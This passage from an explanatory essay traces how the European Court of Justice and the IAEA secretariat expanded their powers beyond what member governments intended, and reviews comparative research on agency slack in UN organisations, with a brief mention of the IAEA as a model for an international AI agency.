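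The Council replied that the Community had only the powers the treaty gave it. The treaty expressly let the Community make trade and association agreements with other countries, but the transport chapter had no such clause. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, AETR, Case 22/70* (1971) established that the power to make agreements with other countries could also follow from other parts of the treaty and from laws the Community had passed. Once the Community had common rules on a subject, member governments could no longer make agreements with other countries that affected those rules, even if they all acted together.

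Governments had made this ruling easier to reach by adopting a regulation in 1969 under which the Community would conduct any negotiations with non-member countries needed to implement it. They also kept the agreement they had negotiated, because the judges accepted that the talks had begun before the regulation existed and dismissed the Commission's case.

### How private lawsuits enforce European law

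The Dutch and Italian cases both reached the Court through preliminary references, a procedure in Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome.

1. A person or company argues in a national court that a national law or decision conflicts with European law.
2. The judge can pause the case and ask the European Court of Justice what the European rule means. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask.
3. The European judges interpret the rule. Officially they don't rule on the national law, but their answer usually makes clear whether such a law is acceptable.
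4. The national judge decides the case, if necessary by setting the national law aside.

Alter, in *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?*, argues that governments never planned for national judges to do this. She read the parliamentary debates about the treaty and interviewed people who had helped negotiate it. The negotiators had expected references to help national judges with unclear European rules and to let firms challenge European officials. They thought only the Commission or another government would accuse a member state of breaking the treaty. Federico Mancini, a judge on the Court, admitted that the Court's answers to references led the national judge "hand in hand as far as the door".

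Under the procedure, governments no longer controlled which cases reached the court. Private litigants brought disputes about matters that governments considered their own business, such as student grants for foreigners and advice from Irish student groups on getting an abortion in Britain. In *The European Union's Legal System and Domestic Policy*, Alter describes how litigants combine victories in court with political campaigns to make governments change policy.

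Rulings were also much harder for governments to ignore when their own courts enforced them. The Treaty of Rome originally provided no fines for noncompliance, so a government could quietly disregard a decision that came only from the European Court.

But national courts could refuse to take part. The Advocate General in Costa's case warned that a conflict with the highest national courts could seriously damage the system (opinion available on Lexploria). In the 1960s Italy's Constitutional Court and France's highest administrative court both declined to put European law above later national laws. *Revolutionizing European law*, a history of the Van Gend & Loos case, concludes that the system remained fragile and that the ruling took full effect only after the Single European Act of 1986.

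### Why governments did not react at first

In 1993, Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli applied Haas's theory of integration to the Court. In their account, litigants, lawyers and judges extend European law because they benefit from it. Judges present each ruling as the result of neutral legal reasoning. This "masks" the politics and "shields" the judges, because critics have to answer in legal terms, where judges have the advantage.

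This helps to explain why rulings were hard to attack. It is weaker as a claim that governments did not understand them. Dutch lawyers had warned in 1962 that a decision for Van Gend & Loos would upset the system the treaty's drafters intended. According to Michel Debré, a former French prime minister, Charles de Gaulle asked in 1968 for changes to the Court's powers. The other governments would not reopen the treaty, especially at France's request.

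Alter thinks governments understood the danger but had little reason to act on it yet. Politicians care most about what happens before the next election, while judges can wait decades for a principle to matter. Suppose a ruling will do a country no harm for five years and then 2 units of harm a year for ten years, or 20 in all. Reversing it now would take effort and goodwill worth 5 units. The country would gain by acting, but a minister who expects to leave office in four years would have to make the effort and would be gone before the benefits began.

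The early rulings suited this way of thinking because they established principles but had little immediate effect. The legal scholar Trevor Hartley, whom Alter quotes, called this a common tactic of the Court. Judges announce a principle with several qualifications and may find a reason not to apply it. If few people protest, they confirm it in later cases and gradually drop the qualifications. A former head of the Commission's legal service told Alter that the Commission helped by choosing cases that would develop the law without arousing political passions.

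A German tax dispute shows how a government could solve its immediate problem without overturning the legal principle behind it. A 1966 ruling by the Court led to hundreds of thousands of claims for refunds of an import tax. The finance ministry called the ruling invalid and told customs officials and tax courts to ignore it, but lower tax courts refused. Government lawyers then brought a test case, arguing that the tax fell under a different treaty article, which individuals could not rely on. The Court agreed, and the claims collapsed. But the original article still had direct effect, and litigants later used the 1966 precedent against Germany and other countries.

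It was reasonable for governments to wait in the 1960s, because few national judges were sending questions to the Court and there was little European law to enforce. Governments also thought they could prevent objectionable laws by controlling the legislative process. By the time the rulings became a burden, national judges were applying them routinely.

### Why governments did not undo the rulings later

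Alter found that governments seldom rewrite even an ordinary law to correct the Court's reading of it. A ruling usually hurts some countries and not others, so it is hard to gather enough votes to change the law. A government that loses can often limit the damage more easily by interpreting the ruling narrowly or compensating the people affected.

The Court based direct effect and the primacy of European law on the treaty, which any one government could stop the others from amending. Several governments were satisfied with the Court. Small countries liked it because each judge had one vote, whatever the size of the judge's country. Germany criticised individual rulings but wanted a Europe governed by law.

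Geoffrey Garrett instead argued that if governments had neither changed nor evaded the legal system, it must serve their interests. Garrett and Barry Weingast also argued that judges had good reason to stay close to what powerful governments would accept. The judges served renewable six-year terms, and many might want government jobs when they returned home.

Alter calls the argument from inaction circular, because governments would have done nothing whether they liked the rulings or could not agree to reverse them. Researchers face the same problem when they count punishments. She also doubts that governments could put much pressure on individual judges. The Court publishes one collective decision, so a government can't tell how its judge voted, and many judges had secure jobs waiting at home. Only France and Germany seemed to have chosen judges to restrain the Court.

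How governments negotiated new agreements is better evidence of what they wanted, because each could then withhold its consent. In the late 1970s, France refused to let the Court hear any preliminary references under planned agreements on fraud, although little national sovereignty was at stake. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg refused to ratify the agreements unless the Court could hear them. Garrett's argument therefore fits some governments much better than others, and the governments had no common position for the Court to obey or defy.

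Britain made the most serious attempt to weaken the Court during the treaty negotiations of 1996–97. British opponents of European integration wanted a political body that could veto or delay rulings. The other governments would not consider changes to the Court's basic powers, so Britain made milder proposals. One would have let governments appeal against a ruling, but only to the same Court. Another would have limited the damages a government owed if it had broken European law in good faith. The other governments rejected every proposal. In March 1996, the Court decided that governments could owe compensation for breaking European law, in cases brought by Spanish fishermen against Britain and by a French brewery against Germany.

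The British defeat shows that one large, determined government could not force a change, but not that most governments wanted to curb the Court and failed. Nobody ever assembled the votes to remove the Court's powers, so the Court did not keep them in defiance of governments that had those votes. The unanimity rule let judges go further than several governments wanted, which supports the view that an agent's freedom depends on the terms of delegation.

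### Do judges anticipate governments' reactions?

Judges might still avoid rulings that would provoke governments. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, 2008) tested this with a large set of the Court's rulings from 1987 to 1997. Governments can send the judges written arguments even when they aren't parties to a case, and the paper used these to measure which side governments favoured. It found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on decisions, and attributed this to the threat that governments would disobey a ruling or pass a law to override it.

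But governments may simply support the side with the better legal case, and judges may agree with them for the same reason. Carrubba and colleagues tried to control for this by using the Advocate General's opinion as a measure of legal merit. This only partly solves the problem, because the Advocate General also reads what governments have written.

Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and rejected the conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, and that when governments disobeyed the Court, more lawsuits followed and gave it more work. Even when governments acted to limit a controversial ruling, the judges kept deciding cases in the same direction. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla defended their findings in a reply published alongside the critique.

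Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin returned to the question in 2016, using cases from 1997 to 2008. They argued that because judges cannot be sure how governments will respond, cautious judges look for warnings in governments' written arguments, but sometimes misjudge the risk. *Tending the bar*, a paper about how the Court assigns cases to its judges, cites this research and the 2008 study as evidence that even a highly independent court moderates its rulings in response to governments' signals.

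The correlation could come from persuasion rather than fear. Governments use their written arguments to tell judges what a ruling would cost, and Alter points out that judges have no wish to bankrupt a public pension system. One way to test the two explanations is to compare voting rules. If judges fear an override, governments' views should influence them more when a majority can rewrite the law than when reversal requires a unanimous treaty change, whereas the voting rule should make no difference if good arguments persuade them.

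The dispute is also about how judges decide individual legal points. Judges who yield on the details of a customs or pensions case may still refuse to give up direct effect, so neither side's results show whether governments accepted the founding rulings.

### Partial reversals and open resistance

Governments did agree to limit one expensive ruling. In May 1990, in a case brought by a British man, Douglas Barber, the Court decided that company pensions counted as pay, so employers had to give men and women pensions on equal terms. It was unclear how far this applied to pensions that people had earned before the ruling, and applying it to them could have cost employers huge sums. Governments attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that restricted equal treatment to benefits earned after the ruling, except for people who had already made a claim.

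All the governments could support the Barber protocol because it saved money and left the principle of equal pensions intact. Mancini cited the protocol as one reason the Court had become more cautious by 1995. But the judges had already read it narrowly in 1994, deciding that it did not cover the right to join a pension scheme.

Governments had more success keeping the Court out of new areas. The Maastricht Treaty largely excluded it from foreign policy, policing and immigration. When the Treaty of Amsterdam gave the Court a role in asylum and border policy in 1997, only national courts of last resort could send it questions. On police cooperation, each government could decide whether its courts could send any. Alter sees this as proof that governments had learned from experience. Governments later relaxed most of these limits in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. They attached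 a declaration recalling the Court's rulings on the primacy of EU law but left the principle out of the treaty's articles.

More recent resistance has often come from national courts, on which the system depends. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling that had approved the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It held that the European judges had exceeded their powers by failing to check properly whether the programme was proportionate. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank justified the purchases within three months. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament accepted the explanation, and the purchases continued. The Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in 2021, but dropped them that December after the German government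 formally affirmed the primacy of European law.

Poland's challenge went further. In October 2021 its Constitutional Tribunal ruled, at the prime minister's request, that parts of the EU treaties, as the European Court of Justice interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Polish government was defending changes to the judiciary that the Court had found unlawful. Later that month the Court fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. In December 2025 it ruled that the Polish tribunal had broken EU law.

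The German judges acted independently of their government, which wanted the dispute to end, whereas the Polish ruling supported the government that had asked for it. Critics questioned whether the Polish tribunal was independent. Alter predicted in 1998 that governments would evade the Court more easily where national courts were weak.

Such courts may stop sending cases. Conant suggests in *Court of Justice of the European Union and Crisis in the EU* that this happened in Hungary under Viktor Orbán. Between 2010 and 2016, complaints against Hungary increased at the European Court of Human Rights, a separate body that doesn't rely on national judges to refer cases. Conant takes this as a sign that Hungarian courts were shielding the government from the European Court of Justice. The evidence is indirect, since complaints could also have increased because abuses did.

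Parliaments can resist too. In September 2025 Slovakia amended its constitution to put national law first on matters of national identity, such as family and ethical questions. The Commission opened proceedings against it two months later. None of these disputes has removed direct effect or primacy from EU law, but they show that governments can weaken the Court within their own borders without a treaty change.

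### What a secretariat without courts would lack

A secretariat could use some of the Court's methods. It could introduce a new practice in a harmless case and extend it later, when the ministers who might have objected have left office. Unanimity rules could protect the practice as they protected the Court.

The Court's interpretation of the treaty was legally binding, whereas member governments are usually free to reject a secretariat's opinion about its own mandate. A ruling remains law if governments do nothing, but a secretariat's new programme may never get the money, staff or access it needs unless they act.

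A secretariat also has no litigants to bring it cases. Van Gend & Loos wanted a lower customs duty and Costa was disputing a bill, but their lawsuits let European judges establish principles that no government had asked for. People kept bringing such cases to protect their own interests, at their own expense and without needing governments' permission. A secretariat can look for allies among companies and campaign groups, but those allies normally have no legal right to make a government follow its advice.

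National judges would be the hardest part of the European experience for a secretariat to replace. Alter doubted that even other international courts could repeat it, because most had no direct link to national courts, and governments could often opt out of their jurisdiction. She expected international rules to have most influence when people inside a country could use them against their own government. A secretariat's technical standards could gain that kind of force if national laws required companies or officials to follow them, but parliaments and governments would have to pass those laws.

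## Who enlarged the IAEA's inspection powers?

The IAEA, which some people propose as a model for an international AI agency, has no courts to enforce its decisions. Its inspectors still became much more powerful between 1991 and 1997. They had previously checked the nuclear material that countries declared, but by 1997 they were also looking for material countries might have hidden. By then, governments had approved a model agreement that would let inspectors into many more places.

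The IAEA secretariat wanted broader inspection powers and drafted most of the rules. But governments agreed only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States was also pressing for stricter inspections.

### What inspectors could do before 1991

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency that would mainly reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. He had four tasks in mind for it. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and worked there for more than twenty years, writes in *Looking back* that none of these tasks looked likely to happen soon when the agency opened in 1957.

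The Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but its safeguards mainly covered individual plants or supplies of fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 went further by requiring members without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are exempt from this requirement, though they may volunteer some plants for inspection. They can therefore demand tougher inspections that would place little burden on them.

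A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the standard agreement in 1970–71. The agreement gave the agency the right and duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a country's nuclear material. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the committee rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the country had reported.

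For twenty years, however, inspectors mostly visited declared plants, and could see only agreed "strategic points" inside them. In Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, a single inspector came twice a year, announced the visit long in advance and stayed two days at most, with an Iraqi official present even at dinner. Iraq's main nuclear site had more than 80 buildings that routine inspections did not cover, and some of them housed parts of the weapons programme.

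The standard agreement also allowed special inspections elsewhere in a country if its government had not provided enough information. The agency had carried out only about half a dozen in twenty years, all to recheck material it already knew about. Hans Blix, who headed the secretariat as director general from 1981 to 1997, had asked at earlier NPT conferences for inspectors to have more power. Governments refused, as Blix recalls in Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016).

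### Iraq and the Board's decision of 1992

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council told the IAEA to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice and copy or remove documents. Iraq had lost the war and had to accept these terms, but its officials still obstructed inspectors and once held a team in a car park for four days. By the end of October, inspectors had found three secret programmes for enriching uranium, as well as work on a bomb.

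According to Blix, some American officials wanted to give the nuclear inspections in Iraq to a new body because the IAEA had missed the weapons programme. The US representative on the Board of Governors replied that this would destroy confidence in the agency. The IAEA got the nuclear inspections, but UNSCOM, the new inspectorate for Iraq's other weapons, controlled the budget and could choose sites. The IAEA's powers in Iraq were the broadest it had ever held, but they applied only there and depended on a war, a Security Council resolution and an argument inside the US government.

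Blix wanted to be able to catch the next secret programme. In July 1991 he told the Board that inspectors needed information about suspicious sites, a right to visit them at short notice, and the Security Council's support if a country refused. In December he proposed reviving special inspections and creating an office to collect information from intelligence agencies and other sources. Several developing countries on the Board objected that rich countries might use these measures to hold back their civil nuclear programmes.

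In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's existing right to make special inspections, adding that it expected them to be rare. A country could still turn inspectors away, but the Board could then report it to the Security Council. Governments had already asked Blix in September 1991 to check that South Africa, which had just joined the NPT, had declared all its nuclear material. The agency had to pay for its growing workload under a "zero growth" budget rule.

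### The demand on North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the agency's analysis pointed to several operations, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium.

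The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared buildings, disguised with planted trees, that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Testing the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. Governments had rarely shared such intelligence before 1991, because it revealed what their satellites could detect.

IAEA officials first suggested an informal visit, which they thought would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. When North Korea did not agree, Blix demanded a special inspection in February 1993, the first at an undeclared site. The Board endorsed the demand within four days. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which merely invited it to comply.

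The United States settled the crisis by negotiating directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme in return for two power reactors. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea was to pay more than half. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two buildings, and Fischer writes that the agency was clearly unhappy about this. Blix had the law, the Board and the agency's most powerful member, the United States, on his side, but his inspectors still did not get in, and the United States decided how long they would wait.

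### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The secretariat learned from the dispute that demanding a special inspection could cause a political crisis. Its officials wanted wider access during routine inspections, when asking to see a building would not amount to an accusation. In 1993 they began Programme 93+2, named for the year it started and the two years they expected to need to present their proposals. Fischer writes that Blix decided to start it, while Rockwood says the secretariat acted at the Board's request. Both may be right, since Blix says that after Iraq he asked the Board for more access, and the Board endorsed the programme in December 1993.

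The secretariat divided its proposals into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed governments' consent.

| Measure | What it added | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Inspectors could test for traces of secret nuclear work at sites they already visited | Existing agreements |
| Evaluating the whole country | Analysts could compare information from all of a country's plants instead of judging each separately | Existing agreements |
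| Wider access inside declared plants | Inspectors could go beyond the agreed strategic points | New consent |
| Access to whole nuclear sites | Inspectors could check what other buildings on the site were for | New consent |
| Access to related factories | Inspectors could visit places such as factories making parts for enrichment plants, even if these held no nuclear material | New consent |

An IAEA record from 1995 describes this division as the secretariat's own view of the law. Officials therefore had a good deal of influence over which measures governments would have to approve individually. The Board still had to accept their view, and did so when it approved the first group of measures in June 1995.

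The rest took two more years. Blix recalled writing most of the draft with Rockwood and another American on the staff. The United States was the keenest supporter, while Germany was more restrictive. Several European Union governments argued that the inspections could expose commercial secrets or conflict with their constitutions, and would burden only countries without nuclear weapons.

Blix wanted inspectors to be able to travel without visas, as chemical weapons inspectors can. Mohamed ElBaradei, then a senior IAEA official, worked with the Canadian chairman and a small group to soften the draft, and the visa exemption was dropped. Blix thought some of these concessions were unnecessary. A committee open to all member states then completed the text after 55 meetings, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

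The protocol binds only countries that accept it. Blix thought that more than a hundred had done so by 2016, but a government with something to hide can decline.

Governments were less generous with money. In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, Hibbs (2017) describes a long-standing bargain in which rich countries that wanted more inspections also had to pay for more technical aid to poorer ones. Between 1970 and 1994, the annual safeguards budget grew from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the aid fund grew from about $5 million to about $50 million.

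The secretariat presented its reforms partly as a way to save money. For example, if inspectors were confident that a country had no secret plant for extracting plutonium, they could visit some of its power reactors once a year instead of four times. But auditors for the US Congress warned in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) that the agency had no long-term plan for the new measures and might have to ask the United States for more money.

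### Safety and security after Chernobyl and 11 September

The IAEA's work on nuclear safety, which aims to prevent accidents, followed a similar pattern but produced weaker powers. The Statute required the agency to set safety standards, and the agency's founders expected it to inspect plants for compliance. The secretariat tried to make the standards binding as early as the 1960s, but Hibbs writes that the Board never agreed. In the 1970s the agency gave up its aim of inspecting plants because no treaty obliged countries to accept inspections.

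After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, Blix went straight to the Board. Within five months, governments had signed two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping affected countries. A third, on the safety of power plants, followed in the 1990s. It made the IAEA its secretariat but gave the agency no power to make rules or check that countries followed them.

Officials also tried to use the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan to get governments to commit formally to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. A disaster evidently makes governments more willing to listen, though they can still refuse what officials ask for.

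The agency has some informal influence over safety. Western governments whose companies sell reactors urge buyers to invite IAEA experts, and people may suspect a government that refuses of hiding something. This resembles the expert authority Barnett and Finnemore describe, because governments follow the agency's advice without a legal duty to.

Nuclear security, which means protecting material from thieves and terrorists, doesn't appear in the Statute. The agency took up the subject in the 1970s and expanded its work when smuggling increased after the Soviet collapse, and again in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 it set up a Nuclear Security Fund, financed by voluntary contributions, so donors could pay for work that other members did not want in the regular budget. Many developing countries resisted a larger role for the agency, and a stronger treaty on protecting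 nuclear material took effect only in 2016.

Voluntary contributions let the IAEA enter a new field without every government's support, but donors can stop giving and countries can decline the help. Safeguards agreements bind the countries that sign them, which has made governments more willing to fund inspections from the regular budget.

### Did the agency gain authority, or did it serve the United States?

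The political scientist Robert Brown thinks the IAEA became powerful because governments kept giving it work. In *Nuclear Authority*, Brown (2015) asks how an agency that states created to help them cooperate gained power over them. His earlier talk, *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (2012), describes how the agency went from "super-power pawn" to a forum for many countries and finally to an authority.

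Brown defines authority as the power to issue rules and commands that others expect to have to obey. Governments need nuclear disputes judged by someone with technical knowledge who stands apart from their politics. Each time the IAEA does this well, governments have more reason to use it again, and over time they come to treat its judgements as binding. This resembles Alter's view that an agent can become more like a trustee as its reputation grows.

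The inspections in South Africa fit this argument. Blix said their thoroughness improved the agency's standing and that nobody had since questioned the result. But governments did not always want more from the IAEA. Blix offered to have it verify the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but governments created a separate organisation instead.

The IAEA may instead have grown because it was useful to the United States and its allies. GAO's auditors described the drive to strengthen safeguards as an international effort "led by the United States". The United States also supplied the intelligence on Iraq and North Korea. UNSCOM chose the entire team for one IAEA inspection, and Blix believed that the CIA was behind the choice. He also recalled that in 1997 and 1998 the agency avoided telling the Security Council that nothing remained of Iraq's nuclear programme, because "the US would have jumped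 at us". Inspectors could not have proved this anyway, but his remark suggests that the secretariat considered how the United States would react, much as World Bank staff may do.

This reading does not easily explain events under ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix in December 1997. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month and found no such programme.

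The US government then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, arguing that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two. The IAEA had not followed that rule. Blix had served for 16 years and his predecessor, Sigvard Eklund, for 20. A director general needs two-thirds of the Board's 35 votes, so the United States needed at least 12 votes to block ElBaradei. It found little support and dropped its objection in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus.

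Critics said that ElBaradei was acting as a diplomat instead of the head of a technical agency. In 2007 he agreed with Iran on a plan to answer questions about its past nuclear work. American and European officials complained that this undercut the Security Council's demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Washington thought this too lenient, but the Board did not dismiss him. His case shows that one powerful government could not easily remove a director general whom most of the Board supported, although the invasion of Iraq had already shown that such a government could ignore his findings.

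Blix had sought stronger inspections before 1991 and failed. This is the best evidence about why the IAEA's powers later grew, because governments' wishes had changed since then more than his had. Iraq's programme had shown that existing inspections could miss an effort to build a bomb. The United States also wanted reform, so a less ambitious director general would probably still have gained some new powers.

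The secretariat had more influence over what those powers were. Its officials decided which measures needed new consent, and they wrote the draft that governments negotiated over. Officials took the initiative with governments' consent, and a shock they had not caused helped them.

### The dispute over the state-level approach

Officials met more resistance when they developed their powers without asking for a new agreement. Under the older system, the number of inspections depended mainly on the type of plant and the amount of material in it, so similar plants were treated similarly. Under the state-level approach, the secretariat plans inspections for each country as a whole, using everything it knows about that country. It began using this approach in some countries after 2002, and in 2010 it said it would extend it to all countries.

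Russia objected in 2012. This surprised Rockwood, because Russia had backed the earlier reforms and has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that some Russian experts linked the issue to a belief that the West had brushed Russia aside after the Cold War. Many states also objected to mentioning the approach in the 2013 safeguards resolution, according to a post by a critic who welcomed the objections (Arms Control Law, *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution*, 2013).

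Russia argued in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Berdennikov, 2014) that if officials could choose how closely to inspect each country, they might favour some governments and punish others. It also warned that foreign intelligence services might feed the agency false information or use its inspectors to check their own intelligence. Russia wanted the secretariat to reveal where outside information came from and defend it openly before the Board. That would protect countries from false accusations but also discourage governments from sharing secrets.

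The dispute was also about who controls inspections. Berdennikov denied that the secretariat alone was responsible for carrying out safeguards and said that member governments could set the main rules. A few states went further and argued that inspectors could look for undeclared material only in countries that had accepted the Additional Protocol. Rockwood called this "disingenuous", because the Board had confirmed the right to look for such material several times between 1991 and 1993. She had helped draft the protocol and so had a stake in the answer, but the 1971 negotiators refused to limit inspections to reported material, which supports her view.

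Governments made the secretariat explain its approach. An 11-page report in 2013 did not satisfy them, so the director general produced a much longer one, *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014), promising that the approach would create no new rights or obligations and that political considerations would play no part. At their annual meeting, the member states then passed a resolution requiring the secretariat to consult closely with each country and get its agreement on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. In the near term, the secretariat would concentrate on 53 countries where it already used the approach.

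Officials kept the approach but had to accept closer supervision. In their 2024 resolution, members still noted that safeguards agreements should let the IAEA verify that declarations are correct and complete. Russia and its supporters had slowed the secretariat but had not taken back the powers it gained in the 1990s.

### Iran's refusal since 2025

The IAEA's legal rights are of little use if a government keeps inspectors out. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026.

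Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency would normally check such material every month, but it cannot say what has happened to the stockpile. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits it does not know the plant's exact location.

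Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks about inspections could not proceed while President Donald Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) explains that Iran also worried that information about its programme might leak, after the United States offered up to $20 million for such information. Iran promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed.

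Rafael Grossi, the current director general, has pressed Iran for access, calling it Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran has other reasons to refuse, but its fear of leaks resembles the problem Blix saw in Iraq. Inspectors can find hidden sites more easily with intelligence from powerful governments, but close ties to those governments give suspicious countries a reason to keep them out.

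At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, Iranian state media, 2026).

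## When secretariats escape control and how governments take it back

Researchers study the European Commission, the European Court of Justice and the IAEA partly because these bodies are unusually powerful. What helped them may not help weaker ones. Researchers can check this with studies that compare many organisations.

### Sixteen UN institutions compared

Heldt and colleagues compared sixteen UN institutions using reports by the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that evaluates 28 UN entities. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganisation, which gave them seventeen cases.

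They inferred slack from four reactions by governments: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. An organisation scored 0 if the reports showed none of these, 0.3 for one, 0.7 for two and 1 for three or more. A reaction with heavy emphasis in the reports could count twice. Eleven of the seventeen cases scored at least 0.7, their threshold for slack.

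They also scored four features of each organisation from 0 to 1.

- Staffing rules favour the agent if the secretariat recruits and promotes people itself. They favour governments if governments vet candidates or pay for particular posts.
- Outside access is wide if many campaign groups, companies or other organisations take part in the work.
- Authority is extensive if the head of the organisation lets departments and regional offices make their own decisions. The head can then blame them when governments complain.
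- A mandate is vague if it sets out broad aims without saying what the organisation should do to reach them.

Heldt and colleagues then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways. The researchers sorted the cases into these combinations and kept the combinations whose cases consistently showed slack.

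The last step is to drop any feature that makes no difference. For example, organisations with favourable staffing rules and wide outside access showed slack whether their mandates were vague or precise, and whether authority was centralised or spread out, so only staffing and access remain in the result.

This left two paths to slack, both of which involve the secretariat controlling staffing. In the first, outsiders also have wide access, as at the WHO, the ILO and the Universal Postal Union. In the second, authority is also spread out and the mandate is vague, as at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, fits both. Together the paths account for nine of the eleven cases of slack.

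In the scores, slack was far more common when the secretariat controlled staffing, appearing in ten of those eleven cases but only one of the six in which governments controlled it. A vague mandate made little difference by itself, since slack appeared in five of the eight cases with vague mandates and six of the nine with more precise ones.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) controlled its own staffing but did little that its member governments didn't want. Its mandate was precise, and few outsiders took part in its decisions. It also relied heavily on temporary staff, issuing 6,477 short-term contracts in the year to June 2001, almost twice the number of its regular staff. People on short contracts have little time to develop shared aims of their own.

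The method cannot show that staffing rules cause slack. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* reports that the WHO and UNESCO have been free to recruit without governments' explicit approval since they were founded, so at those two organizations, at least, slack did not cause the rules. But governments that control hiring may have less need for monitoring committees and budget cuts, and the study would then record less slack even if staff behaved the same way.

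The scores can also miss governments' reactions. They show no budget cut at the WHO, although the article cites the freeze of the WHO's regular budget in the 1990s as a response to slack. A high slack score also doesn't necessarily mean that a secretariat is expanding its power. UNCTAD got the highest score partly because inspectors found mismanagement and "organizational malaise".

### Does tighter control mean less slack?

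If staffing rules do matter, governments might prevent slack by controlling who gets hired. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein doubt that control is enough. In *More control–less agency slack?* (2024), they separately measured how tightly governments controlled eight secretariats and how inclined the staff were to act on their own.

*Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (Jankauskas, 2021), an earlier version of the research, explains the measures. The researchers rated control higher if evaluators reported to governments instead of the head of the organisation, if the governing body met often, or if governments had a say in senior appointments. They used 131 interviews to judge the staff. They asked, for instance, whether officials regularly looked for new problems to work on and sought outside support for their proposals.

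Tight control and obedience did not always go together, which suggests that governments can waste effort supervising officials who would have obeyed anyway. But the interviews measured entrepreneurial habits, which governments may welcome, so they are only indirect evidence that officials acted against governments' wishes.

Researchers also disagree about which organisations are tightly controlled. Jankauskas and colleagues treated NATO as a case of loose control without slack. Heldt and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cortell and Peterson, describe NATO as designed to leave its staff little room to act alone. If that is right, the staff's obedience is what principal-agent theory predicts.

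The World Food Programme is a better example of trust. Jankauskas found that its member governments relied on informal supervision and its managers tried to balance members' competing interests. Heldt and colleagues found no sign of slack there either, even though outsiders had wide access and authority was spread out. But they judged that its staffing rules favoured governments, so trust may not be the whole explanation.

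### The Commission in 2015 and the WHO in the 1990s

*Regaining control of errant agents?* (Heldt, 2017) examines what happens after slack occurs by comparing the European Commission during the euro crisis in 2015 with the WHO in the 1990s.

In 2015 Greece was close to bankruptcy and needed new loans from the other euro countries. The European Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, called his Commission political and tried to mediate between Greece and its creditors. The German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted less politics in the Commission's work. In July he proposed moving some of its powers, including those over mergers, to independent bodies (Vasagar, Spiegel and Chassany, 2015, *Schäuble outlines plan to limit European Commission powers*).

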